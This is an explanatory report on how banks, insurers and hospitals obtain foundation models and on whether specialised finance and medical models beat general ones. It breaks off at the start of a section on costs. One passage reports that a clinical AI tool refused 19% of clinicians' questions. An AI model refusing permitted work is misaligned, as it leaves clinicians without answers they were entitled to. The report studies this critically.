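# How banks, insurers and hospitals use foundation models, and why they rarely train their own

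## How do banks, insurers and hospitals use foundation models, and where do they get them?

A foundation model is a large AI model that its maker trains once on a very broad collection of data and that many other organisations then use for their own purposes. The best known, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, work mainly with language. They can summarise a contract, extract the figures from an invoice or draft a letter without a separate program for each job. Banks, insurers and hospitals have a lot of this kind of work. Bank staff read loan files and client emails, insurance staff read claims and medical reports, and hospital doctors spend part of every day writing notes about their patients.

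Very few of these organisations made the language model they use. Banks have built other models for decades, and the program that scores a loan application or flags a suspicious card payment is often the bank's own work. But such a program learns from the bank's own tables of past loans and payments, while a language model learns from something closer to a large share of everything people have written. Surveys of these industries mostly count "generative AI", meaning models that produce text, images or code, which in practice are nearly always foundation models or products that contain one.

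### One claim letter, from arrival to reply

Suppose a policyholder writes to her home insurer that a burst pipe has ruined her kitchen floor. She encloses the plumber's invoice and asks what the insurer will pay.

The insurer's software first turns the scanned letter into text and breaks the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. Suppliers bill by the token. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 450-word letter comes to roughly 600 tokens.

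The software then builds a prompt, which is all the text the model receives. The prompt contains the letter and the insurer's standing instructions (reply politely, name the excess, never promise a payment date). It must also include any details of her claim and policy needed for the reply, because these are not in the model's weights, the internal numbers its maker set during training. The weights enable the model to write English and follow the general pattern of insurers' letters.

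Retrieval fills that gap. Before calling the model, the software searches the insurer's own documents for passages relevant to the letter and copies them into the prompt. The search usually works by meaning. A smaller model converts every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The software converts the letter in the same way and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the letter's. If it finds three 300-word passages, on water damage, the excess and exclusions for old pipes, they add 1,200 tokens. The instructions add 400, bringing the whole prompt to 2,200. The model then writes a reply one token at a time, choosing each based on the prompt and what it has written so far. A 300-word reply takes 400 tokens. None of this changes the model's weights, so the insurer uses the same model for the next letter.

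If the drafts are accurate but sound wrong, or the model keeps confusing the insurer's in-house claim codes, the insurer can try fine-tuning. It collects a few thousand old letters, with the replies and codes that staff gave them, and trains the model further on those examples, which changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning suits tone, format and categories. It is poorly suited to facts that change, such as this year's excess, because correcting one means another round of training, whereas with retrieval someone can just replace a document.

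Finally, the claims handler compares the draft with the letter and checks for hallucinations and omissions. A hallucination is a statement the source documents do not support, such as an excess of £250 when the policy has £500. An omission might be leaving out the policyholder's mention that her disabled father lives with her and cannot use the kitchen. The reply will still read well without this detail, so a tired handler is more likely to miss the error. The handler corrects the text, approves it and sends it. A careful insurer also stores the prompt and the draft. Mitton and Smith (2026), in *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, a lawyers' briefing for insurers, recommend this kind of logging because it leaves an audit trail even when nobody can see inside the model.

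How much the person does at this last step varies. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) sorts products into four levels. The AI may only recommend while a human decides, act once a human approves, act while a human can step in, or act alone. The burst-pipe reply is at the second level, because the software prepares the whole answer but sends it only once the handler approves.

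### Five ways to obtain a model

The insurer in this example has five ways to get a model. The table lists them from least to most control for the insurer.

| Way of obtaining the model | Who holds the weights | Who sees the letter | What the firm can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished vendor product | The vendor, or the model maker behind it | The vendor, and usually whoever runs the model for it | Settings |
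| Rented model | The maker, or a cloud company on its behalf | Whoever runs the model | The prompt and the software around it |
| Rented model with retrieval | The maker, or a cloud company on its behalf | Whoever runs the model, who also receives the retrieved passages | The prompt, the software and the documents behind the answers |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | The firm has its own copy | The firm | All of that, and the weights too, through fine-tuning |
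| Model trained from scratch | The firm | The firm | Everything, including the training data |

Finished products often contain another company's model. FIS, which sells software to banks, has an agent for anti-money-laundering work that runs on Claude. An agent is a program in which the model takes a series of steps, such as looking up records, instead of answering once. A bank that buys such a product signs a contract with the vendor but also depends on the model maker. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026) reports that FIS and one of its customers, Amalgamated Bank, expect the agent to cut the time for investigating a case by about 98%. This forecast warrants caution because it comes from the seller and a buyer.

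A firm can rent a model directly, without a vendor in between. It writes its own software, which sends each prompt over a connection called an API to computers run by the model's maker or a cloud company, and it pays for the tokens used. That company has to process the prompt to answer it, but the contract determines whether it may also keep it. Firms commonly demand a zero-data-retention term, under which the supplier stores nothing after answering. The maker also decides when to replace the model with a newer one.

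With retrieval, a firm can keep its document archive on its own systems. The Spanish bank Santander argues for this approach under the name "sovereign RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation, another name for retrieval). It proposes separating the AI model from the corporate memory so that outside suppliers cannot absorb the bank's knowledge. The argument is reasonable, but the protection is only partial when the model is rented, because the passages that match each letter still go to whoever runs the model, and those are by design the most relevant ones. To keep those passages in-house, a bank has to run the model too.

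A firm that self-hosts downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights its maker has published, and runs it on computers it controls. No supplier sees the text the model processes, and none can withdraw the model, since the firm has a copy. But the firm must find the specialised chips, hire people to keep the system running and handle security itself. It can fine-tune the model as it likes within the licence. Some suppliers also offer fine-tuning for models they rent out, but the altered weights normally stay on the supplier's computers, so the firm cannot take the customised model elsewhere.

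Training from scratch means starting from random weights and adjusting all of them using a very large body of data. Bloomberg did this for its 2023 finance model, BloombergGPT, which is still the usual example, partly because few others have done the same. The main deterrent is cost, which a separate section covers.

Few firms use only one of the five options. An insurer might buy a meeting summariser, rent a model for its claims letters and self-host a small one for medical files.

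### What insurers choose

The best evidence on insurers comes from the *Generative AI Market Survey*, published on 2 February 2026 by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisor. In total, 347 insurers in 25 countries responded. They account for an estimated 80% of the premiums that EU insurers write, according to *EIOPA Survey on Generative AI Shows Swift But Cautious Adoption* (2026), a summary by the consultancy iason.

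Of the 347 insurers, 65% already used generative AI and another 23% planned to within three years. Most of the current users were still at the proof-of-concept stage, testing whether an idea works before staff or customers rely on it. The 65% therefore doesn't show how many insurers depend on generative AI for everyday work such as handling claims.

EIOPA (2026) classed 64% of insurers' uses as back-office work, such as extracting data from invoices, audio recordings and medical reports, drafting emails and contracts, and helping programmers and underwriters. The other 36% were customer-facing, mainly chatbots and voicebots, and most of those were trials. Insurers gave efficiency and lower costs as their main motive. They named hallucination as the top risk, and listed data privacy and security among the main obstacles.

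*EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's account of the survey's findings, reports that insurers tend to buy standard products for general needs that give no insurer an edge, such as everyday office productivity. For core processes, where they hope to do better than their competitors, they prefer to develop their own applications around existing commercial or open-source models.

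In the survey, 38% of insurers used retrieval, 21% used fine-tuning and 27% used the model as supplied, with neither. Some insurers may use both. According to DLA Piper, insurers prefer retrieval because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, keeps the insurer in control of its sources, lowers the risk of hallucination and costs less than further training.

Insurers have been slower to let the software act. Of the 957 uses that EIOPA collected, 84 were agents, 49 for customer-facing work and 35 for the back office, and most were at an early stage. A few are already in use, including chatbots that tell customers about their claims and software that summarises customer calls. Mitton and Smith write that, for now, giving an agent free rein outside closely controlled situations "would be a very bold choice". DLA Piper expects agents to spread into claims, underwriting and fraud detection over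 three to five years, provided insurers can explain and trace what they do.

### What banks choose

For banks, the nearest equivalent is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. It also covers insurers and investment firms, so it cannot give a figure for banks alone, and it counts AI of every kind, not only foundation models. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms answered the survey, 105 of them in full, and that 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warned against reading too much into that rise because different firms answered each time.

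Firms have also shifted sharply towards generative AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models made up 17% of AI uses. In 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of the systems that firms reported. The two categories differ slightly, but not enough to plausibly explain so large a gap.

UK financial firms are also buying more of their AI systems from third parties. The third-party share rose from 17% in 2022 to 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Among the systems that firms rate as most material to their business, the share is 53%, up from 35% in 2024. The ten firms that reported the most systems accounted for 43% of the total, so a few large firms heavily influence all these figures.

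The 39% figure probably understates how much these firms depend on outside models. Generative systems make up 56% of the total and third-party systems 39%, so at least 17% of all systems are generative but not counted as third-party. Hardly any of these firms train generative models themselves. Most likely, many of them do what the European insurers do: they build an application on a rented or open-weight model and, reasonably, call the application their own. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked about this more directly in a worldwide survey of 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms. It found that 63% of the financial firms ran internal workflows on external foundation models.

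The survey's respondents mostly used models from a few makers. Among established institutions such as banks and insurers, as opposed to young financial-technology companies, 64% used OpenAI's models, 47% Google's and 24% Anthropic's (firms could name several). Only 9% used no foundation model. Across the whole financial group, 20% used Meta's models and 15% used DeepSeek's. Both makers are known for open weights, but we can't infer from these figures how many firms host the models themselves, because cloud companies also rent out open-weight models. Established institutions run AI on their own premises or on a local cloud more often than the young companies do, which is a better hint of self-hosting. The detailed results give 35% against 16% and the summary gives 39% against 23%, but the gap is wide in both.

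Older kinds of model need to be considered separately from foundation models. In workshops with banks it supervises, the ECB (2025) found that most of the banks in its sample relied on in-house models for credit and fraud, which they hosted with cloud companies. A bank can therefore develop most of its AI for lending without ever having trained a language model. Over 85% of the large banks under ECB supervision now use AI of some kind, according to iason (2026), summarising a speech by the ECB's Pedro Machado, but that figure covers both older models and foundation models.

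Anthropic states that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 are its customers. PYMNTS reported this the day after the company's stock-market debut, but it is a supplier's claim about its own sales, and "customer" can cover anything from one team's subscription to a system that the whole bank relies on. According to the same report, Barclays uses Claude to process about 120,000 client emails a day, which is also best read as a supplier's figure. If each email were as long as the burst-pipe letter, Barclays would send the model about 72 million tokens a day, before counting instructions or replies. The email count doesn't show whether the model sorts the emails, drafts answers or does both, or how often a person has to correct it.

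Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026), which tracks the uses that 50 banks announce publicly, gives some outside support for Anthropic's standing with large banks. It had Anthropic as the leading vendor in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI is far ahead in the Cambridge ranking, but Cambridge asked which makers a firm uses at all, while Evident counts new uses that banks choose to announce. Agents made up 31% of the new uses in Evident's count, double their share in the previous quarter.

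In the UK survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year.

Buying a system can leave a firm with less understanding of it than building one would, which adoption figures do not capture. Only 24% of the UK respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, against 77% for those they developed in-house, and Wraight reports that 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract instead.

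### What hospitals choose

Hospitals mostly use foundation models through finished products, the most familiar of which is the ambient scribe. A microphone, often the doctor's phone, picks up the consultation. Speech recognition turns it into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a clinical note with the usual sections on what the patient reported, what the doctor found and what happens next. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it. The steps are the same as for the claim letter, but the draft is more likely to omit something because its only source is a conversation.

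The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente's patients in northern California, was an early large adopter. In October 2023 it made scribe software available to 10,000 physicians and staff. Within ten weeks, 3,442 of its physicians had used the software in about 303,000 patient visits. The group, rather than the supplier, reported these counts, which measure use but not the quality of the notes.

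Figures for hospitals as a whole are harder to compare with the insurers' 65%. The US health department's technology office found that 71% of the country's general hospitals used predictive AI linked to their patient-record system in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Predictive AI here means tools that estimate, for instance, which patients are likely to deteriorate or be readmitted, and most of them are not language models. Hospitals most often got these tools from the company that already supplied their record system, which usually means that company chooses the model.

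## Does a model built for finance or medicine beat a general one?

Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT because it expected a finance model to handle financial text better than a general one, which was reasonable in early 2023. The company described the work in unusual detail, so it is the best-documented case of a firm outside the AI industry trying the idea. In medicine, by contrast, doctors already use specialised AI products on a large scale. In the summer of 2026, two research groups published tests of the best-known product against general-purpose models and got opposite results.

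### Bloomberg's bet on a finance model

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters, or weights. That was fairly small even at the time, since OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Bloomberg chose this size because recent research had suggested that the biggest models were trained on too little text for their size, and that a smaller model trained on more text could match them.

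The company assembled about 709 billion tokens, roughly half of them financial.

| Text | Tokens (billions) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Financially relevant websites | 298 | 42.0% |
| News from other publishers | 38 | 5.3% |
| Company filings | 14 | 2.0% |
| Press releases | 9 | 1.2% |
| Bloomberg's own news and analysis | 5 | 0.7% |
| Public general text (web pages, books, code, Wikipedia) | 345 | 48.7% |

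Earlier specialised language models were either trained only on text from their own field or adapted from general models. Bloomberg trained its model on both financial and general text from the start because it wanted the model to lead on financial work and stay competent at everything else.

Bloomberg's own writing made up only 0.7% of the training tokens, although few firms in finance publish as much. About four fifths of the financial text came from websites that Bloomberg had picked for quality and relevance, and much of the rest was filings and press releases that anyone can read. Bloomberg's advantage over other model makers was mainly that it had selected and cleaned the text, and only to a small degree that it had text nobody else could get. A bank or insurer trying the same would probably start from a weaker position, because it has no such web collection and much of its private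 text is about its customers.

Anyone who trains a model from scratch has to budget for failed runs. Wu and colleagues published a log of their training, which failed twice before it succeeded. In the first run they fed the model the financial documents in date order, oldest first. The model soon stopped improving, so they shuffled the documents and began again. In the second run the updates to the weights started to grow erratically and progress stalled. The team attributed part of the trouble to a setting that pulled certain scaling weights towards zero when they should have stayed near one. They corrected that setting, added several other precautions, and trained the finished model in a third run on 569 billion of the available tokens.

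Bloomberg compared BloombergGPT with three open general models of the time: GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). BloombergGPT did clearly better on some financial tasks. It scored 75 out of 100 at judging whether a news item or post was positive or negative about a company, while the best of the other three scored 53. On chains of questions about company accounts, it got 43% right against 36% for BLOOM, which had more than three times as many parameters. The gains were slight in two other tests: 82 against 79 for sorting headlines, and 51 against 50 for judging the tone of sentences. At picking out names from financial agreements, it was level with GPT-NeoX, the smallest of the models.

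The financial text probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because BloombergGPT had also trained on more text than many earlier models, and the models it was compared with weren't the strongest general ones available. Wu and colleagues note that OPT, an attempt to reproduce GPT-3, did not match the original.

### GPT-4 against BloombergGPT, task by task

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Bloomberg published its paper. By May 2023, a group from Queen's University in Canada and JPMorgan's AI research department had compared GPT-4 with Bloomberg's model. The revised version of their study, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023), uses the OpenAI models as they stood that July.

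The team tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on eight public datasets without further training, using only prompts. Some prompts included a few solved examples, and for one set of accounting questions they told the model to reason step by step. The team copied BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's own paper and added the best small models that other researchers had trained for each task. The scores below are out of 100. The first six rows use F1, which rises when a model finds the right items and falls when it flags wrong ones. The last two rows give the percentage of correct answers.

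| Task | GPT-4, best prompt | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of sentences in financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Tone of news and posts towards a company | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Tone of tweets towards a share | 72 | no score | 72 |
| Sorting commodity headlines ("price up", "price down") | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations in agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
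| Stating how two names in a filing are related | 47 | no score | 56 |
| Single questions that need arithmetic on company accounts | 78 | no score | 69 |
| Linked series of such questions | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks for which both had a score, by a wide margin where the task involved arithmetic. The cheaper ChatGPT beat BloombergGPT on three of the five but did worse on headlines (75) and names (52).

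BloombergGPT beat GPT-4 on only one task, finding names, and this is weak evidence that finance training helps. The gap was four points on a test set of 98 items, and GPT-NeoX, which had no special finance training, scored as well as BloombergGPT.

The small models make a better case for specialisation. They beat GPT-4 on headlines, names and relations, and it is easy to see why from the case of names. The winner, with 83, was an old-fashioned statistical labeller that had learned from agreements very like the ones in the test. The same kind of labeller scored 17 when it had learned from ordinary news text. A bank with one narrow, steady job and plenty of labelled examples can do very well with a small model, provided the documents don't change much. Li and colleagues suspect that the extra training which makes ChatGPT and GPT-4 good at answering people does little for this sort of labelling.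 Neither GPT-4 nor any model trained for the purpose came close to the finance professionals on the accounting questions, who got about 90% right. (These are 2023 models, and the figures say little about what today's can do.)

The comparison between GPT-4 and BloombergGPT was uneven. Li and colleagues suggest that the general models won because they were larger. GPT-4 had also had extra training to follow instructions, and it may have already seen some of the public test questions. The result is still useful to a firm deciding what to do, because a firm that trains its own model always competes with whatever the big laboratories release next. Bloomberg's finance data gave its model an advantage over the general models it was first compared with, but the next general model outperformed it on most tasks.

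### What Bloomberg uses instead

For three years Bloomberg disclosed little about whether or where it was using BloombergGPT. Wayne Barlow heads products for the Terminal, Bloomberg's subscription service for traders and analysts. In April 2026 he said in A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap* that the model "was a research model and is actually not used at all" in the company's products.

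ASKB is Bloomberg's question-answering assistant on the Terminal, then in beta. It runs on a mixture of commercial models, open-weight models and some smaller language models that Bloomberg builds itself. It works as an agent with several layers, each of which can call a different model. Barlow said the choice of model sometimes depends on speed, which favours a small model, and sometimes on which model is best at that step. When a new model comes out, Bloomberg tests it against its own targets.

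Bloomberg has more than 400 AI engineers, so a lack of staff doesn't explain the decision. Its financial archive still matters to the product, but the models now use it mostly when a user asks a question, through searches that return source documents and figures. These searches can return this morning's news, while BloombergGPT was trained on documents only up to July 2022.

Bloomberg does not publish accuracy figures for ASKB, so outsiders cannot check whether it does better than a general-purpose model with a decent search tool.

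### Medical exams as a yardstick

The first comparisons of specialised and general models in medicine used exam questions. MedQA is a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which American doctors must pass. In 2023 the leading specialised model on MedQA was Med-PaLM 2, a general model that Google had trained further on medical questions and answers.

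Late that year Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tried GPT-4 on the same questions without any medical fine-tuning, changing only the prompt. For each exam question, their method, Medprompt, looked up similar questions that already had answers and added them to the prompt as examples, along with reasoning written by GPT-4. It then asked the question several times with the answer options in a different order and took the most common answer, to offset any bias toward an option's position. GPT-4 got about 90% right, against 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, a later paper on interpreting epileptic seizures, cites the work as showing that prompting alone can match or exceed specialised medical fine-tuning on standard tests. *OpenMedLM*, from 2024, reported a similar result with open models, so the effect was not limited to GPT-4.

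These results are out of date, because the exam hardly separates the models any more. In September 2026 OpenEvidence, an American company whose medical search tool is free to doctors and funded by advertising, announced a new model, Darwin. It answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Claude Fable 5 got two wrong (99.7%), Gemini 3.7 Flash five (99.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol six (99.1%). Darwin also led on three other tests, but the company ran the comparison itself, and only partner institutions and researchers can use the model.

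OpenEvidence itself points out that the tests measure a model working alone, while doctors use such tools to aid their own judgement.

A company's best model can also differ from the one its customers get. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE*, OpenEvidence had announced an earlier perfect score on the licensing exam in 2025, after training what its founder Daniel Nadler described as a more advanced reasoning model. When outside researchers typed 500 MedQA questions into the company's website that September, 89.6% of its answers were correct.

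### OpenEvidence loses one comparison and wins the next

In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues tested two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. UpToDate Expert AI is an assistant from the publisher of a medical reference work that many hospitals subscribe to. Most of the researchers work at NYU Langone, a large hospital group in New York.

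The comparison also included 500 items from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI published, each with a list of points a good answer should cover. The gap on the exam questions was modest, and Claude's small lead over the two specialised tools could have been chance. On HealthBench the gap was large, with the general models scoring between 88% and 97% and the two specialised tools about 75%.

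*Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026. According to the accompanying *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that an OpenAI model had graded answers to an OpenAI test on which an OpenAI model came first. In response, the team replaced the single grader with a panel of three models from three companies, brought in newer general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and dropped its statistics on "clinical tools" as a group because there were only two such tools.

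The study's more important test used 100 questions that clinicians had typed into the hospital's private GPT system in the course of their work. Twelve clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Three of them scored each answer, without knowing which system had written it. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. OpenEvidence averaged 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17, slightly below the free AI summary at the top of a Google search (3.27). Each of the twelve clinicians put the general models ahead. They rarely flagged harmful or invented content, and did so at about the same rate for every system.

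This human-marked test is the strongest part of the study, and after a second round of review the team agreed to call it their primary evidence. The exam and HealthBench results have a further weakness, because they compare older tools with newer models. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the published exam scores, and those of the two tools (89.6% and 88.4%) are the same as in the first version of the study. The team collected them in autumn 2025 but queried the general models in February 2026. For the 100 real questions, the team queried the tools again.

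*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), released soon afterwards, found the reverse. The study used questions that American doctors had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026, with identifying details removed and the wording lightly changed by a model. Doctors compared two anonymous answers side by side and said which was more accurate, more useful, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete. The 149 doctors judged answers to 620 questions, each within their own speciality. The competing models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

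The main measure is win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored plus 25 points, Claude and Gemini scored just below zero, and GPT-5.5 scored minus 21. The widest margin was plus 39, for the quality of sources.

Margins like these can look bigger than they are because many comparisons ended in a tie. Doctors rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 45% of the time, GPT-5.5 more accurate 15% of the time, and the two about equal 40% of the time. If only "much better" counts as a win, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrinks to 10 points over GPT-5.5 and 3 points over Claude.

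| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead on real questions | The three general models | OpenEvidence |
| Where the real questions came from | 100 that clinicians had asked a private GPT system | 620 that doctors had asked OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 clinicians, not matched to topics as far as is known | 149 doctors, matched by speciality |
| How they graded | Each answer on its own, 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
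| How the team queried OpenEvidence | By hand, through the website | By program, through an API |
| Could general models have seen the questions? | Yes for MedQA and HealthBench, no for the 100 | Yes for the HealthBench items, almost certainly no for the 620 |
| Published data | Scoring guide and sample questions | All questions, answers and ratings |

Each kind of system beat the other on questions from its own users. Feng and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that doctors may ask a chatbot different questions than they ask a medical search tool. The sample questions from OpenEvidence are mostly look-ups, such as how soon after delivery to repeat a blood-sugar test or what size separates a lung nodule from a mass. OpenEvidence could also tune its product on this kind of question, while its competitors answered with little prompt engineering.

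The source of the questions can't fully explain the different results, though. Feng and colleagues also ran 187 items from HealthBench, the test on which OpenEvidence had done so badly in the other study, and OpenEvidence still came first, with a smaller lead of 14 points on accuracy. The grading may explain the difference, since doctors comparing two answers may judge differently from a panel of AI models checking answers against a list of points. OpenEvidence may also have improved in the nine months between the two studies.

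The way the answers reached the graders could also have affected the grades. The clinicians in New York gave OpenEvidence its lowest mark, 2.84 out of 4, for clarity. Feng and colleagues used the API because copying text from the website can spoil the layout or cut the text short. If this happened to some of the copied answers, it would partly explain the low clarity mark. Vishwanath's team had no API access, and argued that a tool's layout is part of what doctors get.

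Longer answers also did better. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its pairs, and it no longer trailed on accuracy in the few pairs where its answer was longer. OpenEvidence led even when its answer was shorter, which suggests that length explains GPT-5.5's last place better than it explains OpenEvidence's first place.

Doctors often disagree about what a good answer is, as both studies show. The New York clinicians' agreement on individual answers was only fair by a statistic that allows for chance, though their marks were within one point of each other about nine times in ten. In Feng's study, two doctors judging the same pair of answers were within one step of each other on the five-step scale about three times in four. The typical doctor there spent about two minutes on a pair, which isn't long for reading two medical answers and rating them on five points.

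### Money, motives and replies

OpenEvidence publicly attacked the *Nature Medicine* study and wrote to the journal to demand a retraction and an apology. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute. The company made two main accusations.

One objection was that the general models had seen the test questions in training. OpenEvidence made this case by putting common benchmark questions to other models, as Kucharski recounts in *Benchmark bickering*. The objection is fair for MedQA and HealthBench. Reviewers had raised it before publication, and the authors conceded it. But it does not apply to the 100 hospital questions, which had never been public and gave the same ranking.

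OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the authors had asked it for an API to power a competing in-house product and published the paper after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and the journal required. Oermann's consulting work for Google, which makes one of the winning models, seems more directly relevant, and the first version of the paper lists it. The work had funding from the US National Cancer Institute, the W. M. Keck Foundation and the South Korean government.

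UpToDate's publisher complained that the sample was small, that others could not reproduce it, and that there was no firm clinical standard for a right answer. These criticisms are harder to answer because the 100 questions remain private and the scores record clinicians' opinions of the answers.

OpenEvidence was far more directly involved in the study that it won. It helped to plan the data collection, ran the survey, emailed the doctors and paid them. Feng and colleagues disclose this, and none of them works for the company. They fixed their statistical methods in advance, and the analyst did not know which system was which. These precautions protect the analysis, but they can't undo any bias in who answered. Of the 12,000 doctors OpenEvidence emailed, 149 (1.2%) finished the survey. About half of the graders had an OpenEvidence account. Its lead on accuracy was 34 points among those graders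 and 23 points among the rest, so familiarity seems to matter but does not explain the whole lead.

The New York study is more independent, but the other study is larger, better matched to specialities and open to checking. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, took part in neither. Both told Spichak that the hospital questions were the most convincing part of the New York study. Ghassemi added that a rating for overall quality would favour the general models because they write more fluently.

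A third comparison doesn't settle the ranking either. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and a network called ARISE built NOHARM, a test that measures the harm an AI system's advice could do to patients. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a specialised tool came first on it: Ask, from the doctors' networking company Doximity, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. OpenEvidence disputed Doximity's score and, two months after the July result, announced that its own new model, Darwin, was ahead of general models on the same test. The ranking is less useful to a hospital than the finding that 76.6% of the harmful errors, across all the systems, were omissions.

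### Which part of a specialised tool does the work?

A product such as OpenEvidence combines a language model, which the company may have trained further or perhaps built itself, with a search engine over medical literature, standing instructions that include when to refuse, and a page design. A comparison of finished products gives one score for all of this together. A hospital can use the scores to see which product did better on certain questions in a certain month. They don't show whether medical training helped, and they provide almost no evidence about training from scratch, since the companies keep the make-up of their systems secret. Vishwanath and colleagues admit that they can only guess why the two tools lagged.

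The retrieval layer seems most likely to explain OpenEvidence's strengths. Its largest lead in Feng's study was on sources, and that lead grew to 59 points among doctors who could see the citations. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references the tool gave in reply to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as invented, though three abstracts had attribution errors. Both research teams let the general models search the web, so the contrast was between a selected medical library and the open internet. BloombergGPT may be a parallel case, since careful selection of documents was much of what Bloomberg had to offer.

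A tool can cite good references and still give bad answers. Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references support the statements beside them. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes a University of Wisconsin–Madison study which found that OpenEvidence had misread research and in one case gave a dangerously high drug dose. Retrieval can also make answers worse if the search returns the wrong passage or the model misuses what it retrieves. This is one of the guesses Vishwanath and colleagues offer for the tools' poor results.

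Design choices unrelated to how the underlying model learned medicine also affect the scores. UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the hospital questions, while the general models and OpenEvidence refused between 1% and 3%. A cautious publisher might consider many of those refusals correct, but a clinician who wanted an answer will not score them highly. In their notes on poor answers to the hospital questions, markers described OpenEvidence's as disorganised far more often than any other tool's.

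Google made MedGemma, an open-weight family, by training its general Gemma 3 models further on medical text and images, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the effect of medical training. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma lost only a little general ability compared with Gemma 3 models of the same size. Larger general models often scored higher overall, but MedGemma did well for its size and beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images. The smallest MedGemma cost about one five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. Further medical training therefore looks worthwhile for a hospital that wants to self-host a small model, but a hospital that rents the largest general model has less to gain from it.

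*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found that most of the medical models it tested did no better than several general ones, although the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma often came second overall. Its authors warn against concluding that medical fine-tuning is useless, because the models also differed in age, size and design. They suggest that fine-tuning on a narrow set of medical texts may weaken a model's general reasoning or make it handle loosely worded questions less well.

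No comparable experiment has tested one strong model on the same questions with and without extra medical training, and with and without a medical library, so how much each contributes is still unknown. The general models in both 2026 studies were also newer than many of the specialised models that hospitals have installed, and one *Nature Medicine* reviewer pointed out that such tests partly measure how recent a model is. The authors agreed that their ranking was a snapshot. If general models stop improving so fast, further training and curated libraries could become worth more.

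Some doctors use both kinds of model. Rodman told Spichak that he looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a foundation model for a second opinion. The evidence supports this split fairly well, although the Wisconsin researchers found that OpenEvidence had got a drug dose dangerously wrong. Nobody has yet shown that patients fare better with either kind of system, and Ghassemi told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim this for any of them.

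## What does it cost to train, adapt, host or rent a model?

The choice between these models depends on both quality and price, and they differ much more in price. The most expensive way to obtain a model can cost thousands of times as much as the cheapest.

A short formula is enough to compare them. A firm that owns its model pays this much each month:

*F / L + H*

*F* is what the firm spent on developing the model. *L* is the number of months until a better model is on sale and the firm would rather use that one. *H* is the monthly cost of hosting, meaning the machines and the people who keep them running. A firm that rents pays only for use:

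*tokens used × price per token*

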